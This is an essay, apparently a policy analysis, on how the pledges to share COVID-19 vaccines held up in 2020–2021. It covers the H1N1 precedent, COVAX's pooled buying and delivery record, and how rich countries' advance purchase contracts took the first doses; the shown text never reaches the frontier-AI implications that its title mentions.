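# COVAX and the TRIPS waiver: how promises to share COVID-19 vaccines held up under scarcity, and what that implies for access to frontier AI

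## The vaccine shortage of 2021 and the promises made before it

COVID-19 spread around the world in early 2020. That spring, before any vaccine existed, governments, companies and international bodies promised that every country would get its fair share. The first vaccines reached the public that December. Through most of 2021 there were far too few doses for everyone, and the richest countries got most of the early ones. By 2022 there were more doses than people willing to take them.

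### The pledges of spring 2020

In March 2020 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, called for a joint effort on tests, drugs and vaccines, according to *G20 leaders boost support of the Access to COVID-19 Tools (ACT) Accelerator* (2021), published by the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. WHO launched that effort on 24 April with the European Commission, France and the Gates Foundation. Its aim was "equitable global access to innovative tools for COVID-19 for all", as quoted by Hammond (2020) in *WHO*. The vaccine arm became COVAX, a scheme for buying vaccines jointly and sharing them out. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, told the launch meeting that earlier medical tools had not reached everyone equally and said, "We cannot allow that to happen" (Los Angeles Times, *$8-billion effort aims to speed development of coronavirus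 vaccines and treatments*, 2020). Eleven heads of state took part, but the United States and China did not, an absence that struck Health Policy Watch in *WHO, European Commission Announce Plan To Raise 7.5 Billion Euros*.

China made its own promise on 18 May 2020. In *Fighting COVID-19 Through Solidarity and Cooperation* (2020), a speech to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, Xi Jinping said that a Chinese vaccine "will be made a global public good". The next day the assembly adopted the resolution *COVID-19 response* (2020), which calls for "universal, timely and equitable access" to whatever the pandemic response required. More than 130 countries co-sponsored it, according to PAHO's *Historic health assembly ends with global commitment to COVID-19 response* (2020). The resolution was not binding, as Devex's *Governments strike a deal on COVID-19 review,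 equal treatment access* made clear.

Both texts use the phrase "global public good", but Xi applied it to the vaccine, while the resolution applies it to "extensive immunization". Economists call something a public good when nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Lower transmission of a disease fits that definition fairly well, as does the knowledge of how to make a vaccine, once it is published. A dose does not fit, because its owner can withhold it and only one person can use it. A promise to make a vaccine a public good could therefore mean publishing how to make it or giving doses away, and Xi did not say which. He mentioned "accessibility and affordability in developing countries" but gave no quantity, price or date.

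Within days, the medical charity Doctors Without Borders asked governments to turn their statements into binding commitments, in *MSF welcomes WHO solidarity call for equitable global access to COVID-19 tools* (2020).

The table lists the main events from there to the surplus. Most of the COVAX entries are based on the scheme's independent evaluation, *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), and those on donations are based on *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity*.

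| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April–May 2020 | WHO and partners launch the joint effort; the World Health Assembly calls for fair distribution |
| Mid-2020 | The partners settle COVAX's design; rich governments sign their own contracts with vaccine makers |
| December 2020 | The first approved vaccines reach the public in Britain and the United States; COVAX publishes principles for donated doses |
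| January–February 2021 | COVAX's first doses reach India, then other lower-income countries |
| Spring 2021 | India halts vaccine exports, and COVAX loses its main supplier |
| April 2021 | France makes the first donation to COVAX, of 105,600 doses |
| Second half of 2021 | Donated doses begin to arrive in substantial numbers |
| End of 2021 | COVAX has delivered just under 1 billion doses, against a target of 2 billion |
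| 2022 | Supply outruns demand; in June the World Trade Organization relaxes some patent rules for COVID-19 vaccines |

### Who made the vaccines, and why output grew slowly

Eight vaccines matter most for the events of 2021. A handful of countries made nearly all of them.

| Vaccine | Developer | Main places of production, early 2021 | Doses per course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | Pfizer (US), BioNTech (Germany) | United States, Belgium, Germany | 2 |
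| Moderna | Moderna (US) | United States, Switzerland | 2 |
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | Oxford University, AstraZeneca (UK) | Britain, European Union, India | 2 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Johnson & Johnson (US) | United States, Netherlands | 1 |
| Sinopharm | Sinopharm (China) | China | 2 |
| CoronaVac | Sinovac (China) | China | 2 |
| Sputnik V | Gamaleya Institute (Russia) | Russia | 2 |
| Covaxin | Bharat Biotech (India) | India | 2 |

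By mid-March 2021, China had produced 169 million vaccine doses, the United States 136 million, the European Union 96 million, India 68 million, Britain 19 million and Russia 11.8 million, according to figures from the analytics firm Airfinity cited in the Atlantic Council's *What vaccine nationalism and diplomacy tell us about future pandemics*. These add up to about 500 million doses, and the list includes no African or Latin American country.

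Other manufacturers couldn't simply start making the vaccines, partly for legal reasons. A government grants a patent, usually for twenty years, which gives the holder the right to stop others from making or selling an invention. A firm that wants to make a patented vaccine needs a licence, which is permission from the patent holder or, in some circumstances, from a government. The Serum Institute of India had a licence from AstraZeneca and sold the vaccine it made as Covishield.

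The rest of the answer is know-how, which is what a factory must get right that no patent discloses. Vaccines are biological products, and small changes in temperature, mixing or raw material can spoil a batch or alter what it does. A new producer has to learn the process from someone who already runs it, fit out a plant, train staff, make trial batches and satisfy a regulator that its product matches the original. That takes many months even with the original maker's help, and longer without it. WHO recognised this in its *Solidarity Call to Action*, which asked for the pooling of "knowledge, intellectual property and data".

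Experienced firms struggled too. AstraZeneca produced less vaccine in Europe than planned in early 2021, and the shortfall led to a dispute between the European Union and Britain. Ingredients came from many countries, and the Atlantic Council describes how export controls on them delayed production in some places. In the short run, then, extra money did more to get a buyer doses sooner than to increase the total supply.

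### The arithmetic of scarcity

About 7.8 billion people were alive in 2021, and most vaccines required two doses, so vaccinating everyone would have taken about 15.6 billion doses. The 500 million doses that existed in mid-March were enough for 250 million people, or 3 per cent of the world's population.

By the end of June 2021, roughly 3 billion doses had been given worldwide, according to public tallies. That is enough to give two doses each to 1.5 billion people, or 19 per cent of the world's population. A fifth of a country's population is about enough to include its health workers, its old people and many of those whose illnesses make COVID-19 especially dangerous. In principle, the doses from the first half of 2021 could therefore have covered nearly all of the people most at risk, though some people would have refused, some doses would have spoiled, and some countries could not have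 delivered injections that fast. The shortage was real, but how much harm it did depended heavily on who was vaccinated first.

Geography and income mostly determined who was vaccinated first. By February 2021, ten countries had given three quarters of all the injections. When the Atlantic Council's article appeared a few weeks later, 57 per cent of Israelis and 41 per cent of Britons had received at least one dose, compared with 2.7 per cent of Indians. Many developing countries had not yet given any.

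Comparisons of this kind usually sort countries into the World Bank's low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income groups. The Bank bases these groups on gross national income per person and updates the thresholds every July. From July 2021, low income meant at most 1,045 US dollars a year and high income meant more than 12,695. Ethiopia was then low-income, India lower-middle-income and Brazil upper-middle-income.

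High-income countries secured early access to vaccines chiefly through advance purchase agreements, which are contracts to buy doses before a vaccine is approved or made. The buyer usually pays something up front and accepts that the vaccine may fail. In return, the buyer gets an early claim on the output, and the maker gets money to build capacity while the trials are still running. This is a sensible way to fund a risky product quickly, but it also means rich buyers can reserve most of the early supply before the first dose leaves the factory.

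### The swine flu precedent

The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in 2009. That April a new influenza virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", appeared in Mexico and California, and in June WHO declared a pandemic. Fidler (2010), in *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines*, reports that developed countries placed large advance orders and bought virtually all the vaccine that manufacturers could produce. In May and June, WHO had asked manufacturers to reserve a tenth of their output for UN agencies to buy. Existing contracts prevented many from doing so, according to the official inquiry, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011).

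Donations were meant to fill the gap, and two companies, GlaxoSmithKline and Sanofi Pasteur, promised 150 million doses between them. On 17 September 2009 the United States pledged a tenth of the vaccine it bought. Then production fell behind, and on 28 October the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, said that no doses would go abroad until all Americans at risk had access to the vaccine. By 11 January 2010 some 61 million Americans had received it, and Sebelius announced that 25 million doses were ready to ship (Kumar, Quinn and colleagues, 2012, *US Public Support for Vaccine Donation to Poorer Countries*). Canada, which had ordered 50 million doses for 33 million people, offered 5 million of them the day after it declared its second wave over.

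(Accounts differ on how much the United States had bought. Kumar and colleagues give 250 million doses. Bailey (2021), in *COVID vaccine nationalism*, gives more than 600 million. The lower number looks right, since a tenth of it is exactly the 25 million that Sebelius offered.)

Donors pledged 200 million doses of H1N1 vaccine to WHO and signed contracts for 122.5 million. WHO delivered 78 million doses to 77 countries, or 39 per cent of the pledge. WHO's *H1N1 Pandemic Vaccine Deployment Update* (2010) is the source of a lower figure that also circulates, 60.5 million, but that is an interim count that stops at 1 August 2010. WHO had planned to cover a tenth of the population in about 95 countries with some two billion inhabitants. The 78 million doses amount to about 4 for every 100 of those inhabitants.

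Sources disagree about who made most of the pledges. Kumar and colleagues attribute 120 million of the 200 million doses to governments, while IFPMA (2011), the drug makers' federation, says companies committed more than 80 per cent. The 150 million doses from two firms alone suggest that the federation is closer to the truth.

The timing of the donations was worse than their total. Vaccine was available in the United States and France in October 2009. The first donated shipment to a developing country reached Mongolia in January 2010, and most recipient countries received none until late February or later. Half of the 78 million doses arrived after the end of May. Bangladesh, the largest recipient on the interim list, got its latest consignment on 30 July, eleven days before WHO declared the pandemic over.

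By then the donors had more vaccine than they could use. France had ordered 94 million doses, but only about five million people there were vaccinated. In January 2010 the government cancelled 50 million of the doses, as KFF noted that week. In April, poorer countries were still reporting that they could not get enough vaccine while rich countries threw it away, according to IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010).

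Legal and planning requirements delayed donations too, in addition to donors' reluctance. WHO needed a legal agreement with each donor and with nearly a hundred recipients, and disputes over who would pay for any harm from the vaccine slowed the talks. Recipients also had to submit a plan for using the doses. By the end of May 2010, only 19 of 44 eligible African countries had received any, and the WHO inquiry attributes most of that shortfall to unfinished plans. But these requirements do not explain Sebelius's announcement in October or Canada's timing.

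Fidler argues that rich countries agreed to donate only once sharing required little sacrifice. They had learned that the virus was mild and that one dose per adult was enough, which doubled their supply. Fidler therefore predicted that a more dangerous virus would make governments guard their freedom of action more closely, so a severe pandemic would be unlikely to bring a breakthrough in sharing. COVID-19 was more dangerous, and the late donations of 2021 roughly fit that prediction.

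Governments tried to do better in between. A 2011 agreement offered vaccine makers a choice of commitments, including donating at least a tenth of their pandemic vaccine output to WHO or reserving that much at affordable prices, as KUNC's *WHO Resolves Impasse Over Sharing Of Flu Viruses, Access To Vaccines* (2011) explained. But the agreement covered only influenza, so it didn't apply when a coronavirus caused the next pandemic.

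### Three tests for a sharing promise

The swine flu record shows why a count of doses is a poor way to judge a promise. Kumar and colleagues make the point that fair access depends on timing as well as number, and the Gates Foundation (2009) had included timing in its principles for sharing pandemic vaccine. A third condition belongs beside those two, and the rest of the vaccine story needs all three:

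- **Quantity.** Did the promised amount arrive?
- **Date.** Did it arrive when promised? If the promise named no date, the fair comparison is with the date on which the giver's own people were served.
- **Scarcity.** Did it arrive while buyers still wanted more than the makers could supply?

The scarcity test can look like the date test over again. An invented case shows the difference.

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, have ten million people each, of whom two million are old or ill enough to be at serious risk from an epidemic. One factory makes a million doses a month, starting in January, and one dose protects one person. Northland has bought the whole year's output and promises Southland two million doses "this year". It first vaccinates the nine million people at home who want the vaccine, which takes until the end of September, and then sends Southland the output of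 October and November. Northland has met its promise on quantity and on date, with a month to spare. But the epidemic peaked in May, and many of the Southlanders the doses were meant for have died by the time they arrive. Northland fails on scarcity, because by October the factory can make more doses than buyers want.

Now suppose the two countries split the output evenly from January. By the end of April, each has vaccinated its two million people in danger. Northland then takes everything the factory makes and finishes its campaign at the end of November. Southland has received the same two million doses. The only loss to Northland is that some of its healthier citizens wait longer, the last of them by two months.

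## Pooled buying: what COVAX promised and what it delivered

In pooled procurement, several buyers hand their orders to one agent, who negotiates with the sellers. A small country buying alone has little bargaining power with a large manufacturer. As part of a pool, it can hope for a lower price, less paperwork and perhaps a better place in the queue. Latin American and Caribbean countries have bought routine vaccines this way for decades, through a fund at PAHO, the regional health agency.

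In pooled buying, one agent negotiates for many buyers, while in aid, somebody else pays. COVAX did both, since some of its members paid for their own doses and donors paid for the rest. The European Union also pooled its buying, with the European Commission negotiating vaccine contracts for all 27 members, but that pool served its members and competed with everyone outside it. COVAX's designers wanted rich and poor countries in one pool with doses allocated by need, which nobody had tried on a global scale before.

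### How the scheme worked

Four agencies ran COVAX. CEPI, a coalition that finances vaccines against epidemic diseases, backed developers and some factories. WHO set the rules for allocating doses. Gavi, a public-private alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, raised the money, negotiated the contracts and was legally responsible. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, placed the orders and arranged delivery, and the Pan American Health Organization did the same in Latin America. Gavi's board, which includes representatives of donor governments, the vaccine industry and poorer countries, oversaw the buying. The partners also set up 18 new committees and working groups and adapted at least nine existing ones. Cooper and colleagues put the combined membership of these groups at more than 550 people.

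COVAX had 193 participants. Donors paid for doses for 92 lower-income economies through a fund called the COVAX AMC. The other participants paid for their own doses. Some of them signed an "optional purchase agreement", which let them choose among COVAX's vaccines and order enough for up to half their population.

While vaccines were scarce, WHO's allocation framework required COVAX to offer every participant, rich or poor, enough doses for the most vulnerable 20 per cent of its people before any country could receive more. Up to that threshold, COVAX allocated doses in proportion to population. A joint team from Gavi and WHO used an algorithm to divide each batch, and an independent panel reviewed the result.

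In practice, supply was so erratic that the team often had to share out small lots at short notice, without time to run the algorithm or give countries the three months' warning they needed. Cooper and colleagues count 14 allocation rounds, each conducted differently, plus 13 "administrative adjustments". People outside the team called the process a black box, and COVAX staff could not always explain to a country how they had arrived at its share.

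COVAX never set up the market-wide guarantee in its original design, which would have promised manufacturers as a group that money would be available for any vaccine meeting certain conditions. The model was an earlier scheme for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a common cause of pneumonia. That scheme had a dedicated fund of 1.5 billion dollars and legal arrangements that took years to set up, which was too long to wait in 2020. The COVAX Advance Market Commitment (AMC) kept the earlier scheme's name and 187.5 million dollars of its unspent money, but it worked as a fund for buying doses. COVAX signed contracts with one manufacturer at a time, like any other buyer. Cooper and colleagues think dropping the guarantee was reasonable, though they add that a large sum of money at the outset would have given manufacturers a stronger signal.

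### Two evaluations, both commissioned from inside

Most of what follows is based on two evaluations. Gavi's board commissioned the one by Cooper and colleagues at the consultancy Itad. They studied March 2020 to December 2021, using documents, delivery data, surveys, interviews and case studies of six countries: Brazil, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, India, Senegal and Vietnam. They graded the strength of the evidence for each finding. Few representatives of the 92 funded economies responded to their requests, which is a weakness in a study of whether COVAX served those economies.

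The other is RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), commissioned by all four COVAX agencies. It covers buying and allocation in 2022 and 2023, and support for vaccination campaigns from 2020 on. Its evidence includes about 67 interviews, a web survey of 133 people in 62 countries, and six more country studies. The evaluators had no comparison group, because they could not observe what would have happened without COVAX, and they dropped a planned modelling study of its impact.

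Outside consultants wrote both evaluations, and both criticise the agencies that paid for them. But on why COVAX ran short of vaccine, the second is only partly independent of the first. Itad worked on both, with Cooper as deputy team leader on the second, and RTI International reused the earlier findings on 2020 and 2021 instead of investigating those years again.

### Insurance, market power and the queue

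The case for COVAX's design rested on a chain of three premises:

1. Rich countries will join, because a share in many vaccines insures them against the failure of their own choices.
2. With rich countries inside, the pooled demand gives COVAX market power.
3. Market power gives COVAX a place in the queue for early doses.

The designers were partly right about insurance. Many richer countries did join, and Brazil valued COVAX as a policy against the failure of its other sources. But by the time the design was final, the United States, the European Union, China and Russia had indicated that they would not buy through it. The biggest buyers had little use for the insurance, probably because they could spread the risk across their own contracts. If each vaccine candidate had an even chance of working, independently of the others, a country with one contract would have a 50 per cent risk of ending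 up with nothing, while a country with six would have a 1.6 per cent risk. By August 2020 the United States had deals with at least six developers.

COVAX's portfolio also offered less protection than its size suggested. Storeng, Stein and de Bengy Puyvallée (2021), in *COVAX and the many meanings of sharing*, point out that COVAX had not backed the development of the Pfizer or Johnson & Johnson vaccines, two of the earliest to win WHO approval. Most early doses of Moderna's and AstraZeneca's vaccines went to other buyers. CEPI supported vaccines from Novavax and the Chinese firm Clover, and COVAX ordered them in bulk, but neither vaccine had WHO approval yet in autumn 2021.

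The argument that countries joining for insurance would give COVAX market power has a more basic problem. Self-financing participants were free to sign their own contracts with manufacturers, and most of the richer ones relied on those contracts. A country could therefore join for insurance, as the designers expected, and still add almost nothing to the demand that COVAX bargained with. It could even weaken COVAX by competing with it for the same doses.

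COVAX had little money and few contracts during the decisive months. By December 2020 donors had pledged 2.4 billion dollars to the COVAX AMC but paid in only 400 million. Gavi's rules required funding behind every binding order, and its audit committee at first refused to let Gavi cover the shortfall with its own funds. At the end of the year COVAX had two binding contracts, with the Serum Institute of India and AstraZeneca, for a total of 370 million doses.

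People involved in COVAX disagree about whether more cash would have helped. Gavi and some of the people Cooper and colleagues interviewed blamed the lack of money. Other senior insiders said that no finished deal was ever delayed by a lack of funds. The dates support the second view, at least for some suppliers, since COVAX didn't sign with Moderna or Johnson & Johnson until May 2021, months after substantial funds had arrived. Cooper and colleagues doubt that COVAX could have outbid rich countries even if the money had come earlier.

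COVAX got the lowest prices on the market. This is weak evidence of bargaining strength, because manufacturers customarily charge poor countries less for vaccines. The low prices may also have delayed COVAX's deliveries. If one customer pays three times as much as another, a manufacturer has an obvious reason to serve that customer first.

It is hard to establish how far companies acted on that reason. Many interviewees believed that manufacturers had put COVAX behind richer customers, but no manufacturer has admitted it, and delays also had many innocent causes, including production problems and slow negotiations over who would pay for injuries from a vaccine. One analysis of other buyers found that delivery dates depended most on when contracts were signed. If the same was true for COVAX, its late start would explain much of the delay without any favouritism. Pfizer's first contract with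 COVAX, in January 2021, was for only 40 million doses, and sources disagree about whether Pfizer or COVAX kept the number down.

The contracts are clearer evidence against the third premise. Most set only indicative delivery schedules, and COVAX had little practical recourse when a manufacturer fell behind, so its place in the queue gave it little assurance of timely delivery. The European Union took AstraZeneca to court over late deliveries, but COVAX was in no position to do the same, and confidentiality clauses limited what it could say in public. The contracts also could not release doses that a government refused to let out of the country, as happened when India halted exports.

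### What arrived in 2021

The total for 2021, just under half the target, hides a large difference between the two kinds of participant:

| Recipients | Target for 2021 (million doses) | Delivered (million doses) | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded economies | 950 | 833 | 88% |
| Self-financing participants | 950 | about 110 | 12% |
| Reserve for refugees and others outside national campaigns | 50 | 3.2 | 6% |
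| All | 2,000 | 957 | 48% |

(These are the figures of Cooper and colleagues. The three groups add up to 11 million less than the total, which makes no difference to the argument.)

More than four fifths of the missing doses were meant for self-financing participants. Many of those countries had plenty of vaccine from elsewhere, but others were waiting for COVAX. Colombia and Brazil both complained of late deliveries in the middle of the year and had to vaccinate their priority groups with other supplies. For the funded economies the shortfall was 12 per cent, so it is a misreading of the total to say that COVAX delivered less than half of what it promised the poor.

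The total also overstates what pooled buying achieved. COVAX's designers had planned to buy all 2 billion doses and had deliberately left donations out of the plan, but donations made up about half of what arrived. Pooled buying therefore supplied about 480 million doses in 2021, roughly a quarter of the target.

COVAX did much worse on timing than on quantity. It started quickly by historical standards. Its first international shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, less than three months after the first injections in rich countries, whereas poor countries had typically waited years for new vaccines. Within 42 days of that shipment, COVAX had sent doses to 100 countries, but only 38 million in total. By mid-October it had delivered only 344 million, according to Storeng and colleagues, so nearly two thirds of its doses for the year arrived in the last eleven weeks.

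COVAX did badly when vaccines were scarce. In early and mid-2021, when doses were hardest to get and people in poor countries were most eager for them, it had few to send. By the first quarter of 2022 it had more than enough, with access to as many as 4 billion doses of ten vaccines, and it was soon trying to get out of some of its orders.

This mattered most to countries that had few other ways to get vaccine. In 2021, COVAX supplied 79 per cent of all vaccine received in low-income countries, 38 per cent in funded lower-middle-income countries (excluding India) and 1.3 per cent in self-financing high-income countries.

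By the end of 2021, COVAX had sent low-income countries about 22 doses for every 100 people. At two doses each, that was enough to fully vaccinate about 11 per cent of their population, a little over half of COVAX's 20 per cent goal.

Far fewer people than that received them. At the end of 2021, only 9 per cent of people in low-income countries had had a first dose from any source, and about 5 per cent were fully vaccinated. Many doses had only just arrived, and some came close to their expiry date. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, vaccine went to places with refrigerators, and health workers could rarely move it to another province afterwards. In Senegal, a lower-middle-income country, COVAX's doses arrived after supplies from elsewhere, when demand had already fallen. Money for vaccination campaigns was also late. Gavi had expected the World Bank and others to pay for them and did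 not approve its own funding, 775 million dollars, until June 2021. Little of that money reached countries that year.

So extra doses in December could not have made up for the missing ones in May. Giving more doses in May would also have required nurses, syringes and cold storage. Cooper and colleagues report that officials in low-income countries complained of shortages of both vaccines and the resources to deliver them.

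### The totals at closure

COVAX closed on 31 December 2023. Gavi (2023) told its board that COVAX had delivered 1.97 billion doses to 146 countries by 2 October of that year, including 1.76 billion to 87 funded economies. It had almost met its 2021 target of 2 billion doses, about two years late. By then demand had fallen sharply. Gavi also reported to the board that funded economies had first indicated a need for nearly 550 million doses for 2023 but requested 120 million.

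According to CIDRAP's *COVAX winds down with COVID vaccine shift to regular programs*, about 57 per cent of people in the funded economies had completed a first course of vaccine by the time COVAX ended, compared with 67 per cent worldwide. The gap would be much wider without India, which ran its own large campaign. Excluding India, the figure for the funded economies is 49 per cent. In low-income countries, only 36 per cent of people had received at least one dose.

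The fairest standard for COVAX is probably the coverage of the people whom the 20 per cent rule put first. Here are RTI International's figures for them, from the countries that reported data:

| Income group | Health workers with a full first course | Older adults with a full first course |
|---|---|---|
| High | 89% or more | 95% |
| Upper-middle | 89% or more | more than 75% |
| Lower-middle | 89% or more | more than 75% |
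| Low | 66% | 39% |

Six in ten older people in low-income countries still lacked a full course three years after the first vaccines. There had been a surplus on the market for two of those years, so shortage can't fully explain the gap. Many of these countries had only ever run vaccination programmes for children and had no routine way of reaching older people. But late supply and weak campaigns compounded each other, since doses arrived in bulk when the public had stopped worrying about the disease.

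Two figures in RTI International's documents are wrong or misleading, and both have a bearing on how well COVAX seems to have done.

One is the date of the first vaccination in a low-income country, which the full report gives as February 2022 and RTI International's short brief of May 2025 repeats. This can't be right, because Togo, a low-income country, received its first doses in March 2021 and had fully vaccinated 93 per cent of its health workers by the end of May. The 9 per cent coverage that Cooper and colleagues report for December 2021 also rules the date out. The same passage has vaccination under way in 88 per cent of high-income and 30 per cent of lower-middle-income countries by that February, which fits its figures for January 2021 (73 and 1 per cent) but makes no sense a year later. The year is almost certainly a slip for 2021, and it makes COVAX look a year slower than it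 was.

The other is COVAX's share of the world's vaccine doses. The full report gives about 8 per cent in its background chapter and almost 13 per cent in its findings, and the brief gives only the higher figure. Dividing COVAX's 1.97 billion delivered doses by the 13.7 billion that people had received worldwide by the end of 2023 gives 14.4 per cent. This is a little too high, because some delivered doses were wasted rather than injected. If COVAX's true share was 13 per cent, manufacturers delivered about 15 billion doses worldwide and people used nine tenths of them, which is believable. A share of 8 per cent would require nearly 25 billion delivered doses, so the higher figure, about one dose in eight, is the right one.

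### Rich countries that took COVAX doses

In the third allocation round, for delivery between April and June 2021, COVAX assigned 270,000 doses to Britain. About 20 per cent of people there had already received a first dose in February, and 60 per cent had by June. Canada, which had ordered several times as much vaccine as its people could use, also took doses from COVAX that spring, and both countries acted within the rules.

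The rules allowed it because the allocation counted only what came through COVAX. A country that had vaccinated half its people from its own contracts ranked equally with one that had vaccinated nobody. Gavi and WHO staff disagreed about this. Supporters of the rule argued that COVAX had legal obligations to participants who had paid, that data on other supplies were poor, and that it would look bad to penalise countries for finding vaccine elsewhere while COVAX itself was failing to deliver. The argument about data is weak, because WHO was publishing every country's vaccination coverage at the time. In September 2021, after allocating almost 500 million doses under the old rule, the team began to take coverage into account and sent more to the countries that were furthest behind.

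The rich participants did help COVAX financially. Their payments arrived before most of the donors' money and covered most of the first Pfizer contract. They also paid most of COVAX's running costs, in effect subsidising the management of the fund for poorer countries. By October 2021, Canada was one of only five countries that had paid at least their requested share towards the wider effort on tests, drugs and vaccines, which included COVAX.

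The amounts were also small. Britain's 270,000 doses would have fully vaccinated 135,000 people. All self-financing participants together, most of them much poorer than Britain, received about 110 million doses in 2021. If all of those had gone to the funded economies, their supply would have risen by 13 per cent. Sending them only to low-income countries could have made a considerable difference, since those countries have around 700 million people and had received only about 150 million doses from COVAX by the end of the year. But either choice would have taken doses from Colombia as well as from Canada.

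Cooper and colleagues conclude that the benefits of including high-income countries did not outweigh the added complexity and the distraction from the main task, and that a future scheme should concentrate on countries that cannot buy for themselves. That seems right, given how little market power the rich members brought. Such a scheme would also be a large retreat from the original idea, because a pool without rich countries is much closer to ordinary aid.

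### Did COVAX fail, or did others fail it?

COVAX's defenders blame others for the 2021 shortage. Rich governments bought up the early doses, India stopped exports, and manufacturers delivered late. Gavi could not compel any of them. Cooper and colleagues partly agree and call the outcome "a failure of international solidarity".

COVAX's designers knew by the summer of 2020 that rich countries would buy for themselves, but they misjudged how much and how fast. This was a real possibility after the swine flu pandemic, yet they had no plan for it. They also had no arrangements for surplus doses, which rich countries first offered in late 2020. Gavi's officials would not criticise hoarding openly until late 2021, on the grounds that criticism would change nothing and that they depended on the same governments for money. Cooper and colleagues call this silence a missed opportunity. They may overrate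 the force of public criticism, but the silence left participating countries without a proper explanation of why their doses hadn't come.

Storeng and colleagues make a more radical criticism. They argue that COVAX shared risk, doses and costs, but that its constant talk of sharing drew attention away from the fact that it did not share the knowledge and technology for making vaccines, or the power to decide. Public money reduced the companies' risk, while the companies kept the profits and prices and contracts stayed secret. In their view, COVAX also served as a reason to refuse other remedies. They quote a European Union ambassador who said that Europe supported COVAX and not the proposed waiver of patent rules.

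On technology, the evidence for this criticism is mixed. COVAX did neglect the subject, and outside its deal with the Serum Institute, its purchase contracts included no conditions about sharing know-how. But manufacturers with more orders than they could fill probably would not have accepted such conditions from one of their weaker customers. Cooper and colleagues add that nearly all the firms able to make these vaccines to international standards were already doing so, which limits what sharing know-how could have achieved within the year.

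The complaint about power is better founded. Low- and middle-income countries had very little part in the original design, and Gavi relied on WHO and UNICEF to tell it what they needed. Gavi's main defence is that broad consultation would have taken time, but donors were still heard. Britain pressed COVAX to admit self-financing participants and then to offer the optional purchase agreements, which some donors tied to their cash contributions. Manufacturers secured terms that shifted liability for injuries onto the governments receiving the vaccine. The funded economies had an "engagement group", whose calls drew up to 400 people at a time, but it had little influence on strategy.

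One can't show that different decision-makers would have got more doses out of manufacturers in early 2021, as the supply problem had other causes. But recipients and aid workers might well have caught some of the scheme's other failures, such as those of the reserve for refugees. The reserve depended on manufacturers waiving their liability terms for aid agencies, which could not take on the legal risk as governments did, and on somebody else paying for the injections. Neither assumption held, and the reserve delivered about a sixteenth of what COVAX had planned for 2021.

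Some COVAX leaders later admitted that they had designed the scheme from the top down. Countries that felt little ownership of it and waited through mid-2021 without knowing when their doses would come looked for other suppliers. In Africa, many turned to the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust, a pool African states had set up for themselves.

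## Buying ahead: how rich countries' own contracts took the first doses

The African pool made its first purchase commitment in April 2021. The first high-income country to order a COVID-19 vaccine had signed its contract eleven months earlier, in May 2020, according to Agarwal and Reed's *Financing Vaccine Equity* (2022), a study of vaccine contracts by economists at the International Monetary Fund and World Bank. By April 2021, other governments had reserved most of what the leading manufacturers could make that year.

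Rich countries had bought ahead through bilateral contracts, which are advance purchase agreements made outside COVAX between one manufacturer and one government or bloc, such as the European Union. If the manufacturer can't raise its output in the short run, filling one order delays the next, which can crowd out other buyers. A country can therefore set its neighbour back by months even if it injects every dose on the day it arrives. Hoarding is different, and means holding doses, or claims on doses, without using them. A contract may also pay for a new production line, which speeds up deliveries for every buyer in the queue. A single contract can crowd out other buyers, lead to hoarding and expand production, so its critics and its defenders can both be right about it.

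### What governments had ordered

By August 2020 the United States had bought 800 million doses of six vaccines, with options on another billion, as Axios reported in *Countries put their populations first in scramble for COVID vaccines* (2020). Britain had ordered 340 million doses for 67 million people, or about five each. The Independent's *UK pre-orders highest rate of coronavirus vaccines in the world at five doses per person* puts Britain's total at 380 million, which reflects either a later order or a different way of counting.

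In September 2020, Oxfam added up the published orders for five vaccines in late-stage trials (*Small group of rich nations have bought up more than half the future supply*). Rich countries that together had 13 per cent of the world's people had ordered 2.73 billion of the 5.3 billion doses, or 51 per cent. That is about 2.7 doses per person, compared with 0.4 for everyone else. Oxfam put the five manufacturers' combined capacity at 5.94 billion doses, so buyers had already reserved nearly nine tenths of it.

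The other 49 per cent included orders by China, Brazil and Indonesia, and only 300 million doses pledged to the COVAX AMC.

Agarwal and Reed's count of contracts shows how much earlier the rich countries signed:

| Income group | Contracts | First one signed | Average month of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 211 | May 2020 | December 2020 |
| Upper-middle | 135 | August 2020 | February 2021 |
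| Lower-middle | 105 | August 2020 | March 2021 |
| Low | 8 | February 2021 | May 2021 |

At the end of 2020, COVAX had two binding contracts for a total of 370 million doses, less than half of what the United States alone had secured by August. Its first contract with Pfizer, in January 2021, added enough doses for 20 million people.

### A queue with three buyers

A hypothetical example shows how order dates affect deliveries when output is fixed. One factory makes 4 million doses a month, starting in January, and one dose protects one person. Country A has 10 million people, B has 20 million and C has 30 million. Each orders one dose per inhabitant, A in June of the year before, B in September and C in December.

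If the factory fills the orders by date, A receives the first 10 million doses, B the next 20 million and C the rest. C can cover a fifth of its people only after the factory has made 36 million doses, which takes nine months. If the factory instead divides each month's output by population, all three countries reach that level once it has made 12 million.

| Country | 20% covered, orders filled by date | 20% covered, output split by population |
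|---|---|---|
| A | Mid-January | End of March |
| B | Mid-April | End of March |
| C | End of September | End of March |

Country A does not have to give up its early order entirely. Suppose the factory splits its output by population until every country has covered 20 per cent of its people, as WHO's framework for COVAX required, and then goes back to filling orders by date. This delays the end of A's campaign by two and a half months, from mid-March to the end of May, and brings C's first 20 per cent forward by six months.

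The delays so far are all due to crowding out. If A instead orders 20 million doses, twice what it needs, and takes delivery of them all, B doesn't reach 20 per cent until the end of June and C until mid-December, while 10 million doses sit in A's freezers. Hoarding adds two and a half months to both B's wait and C's.

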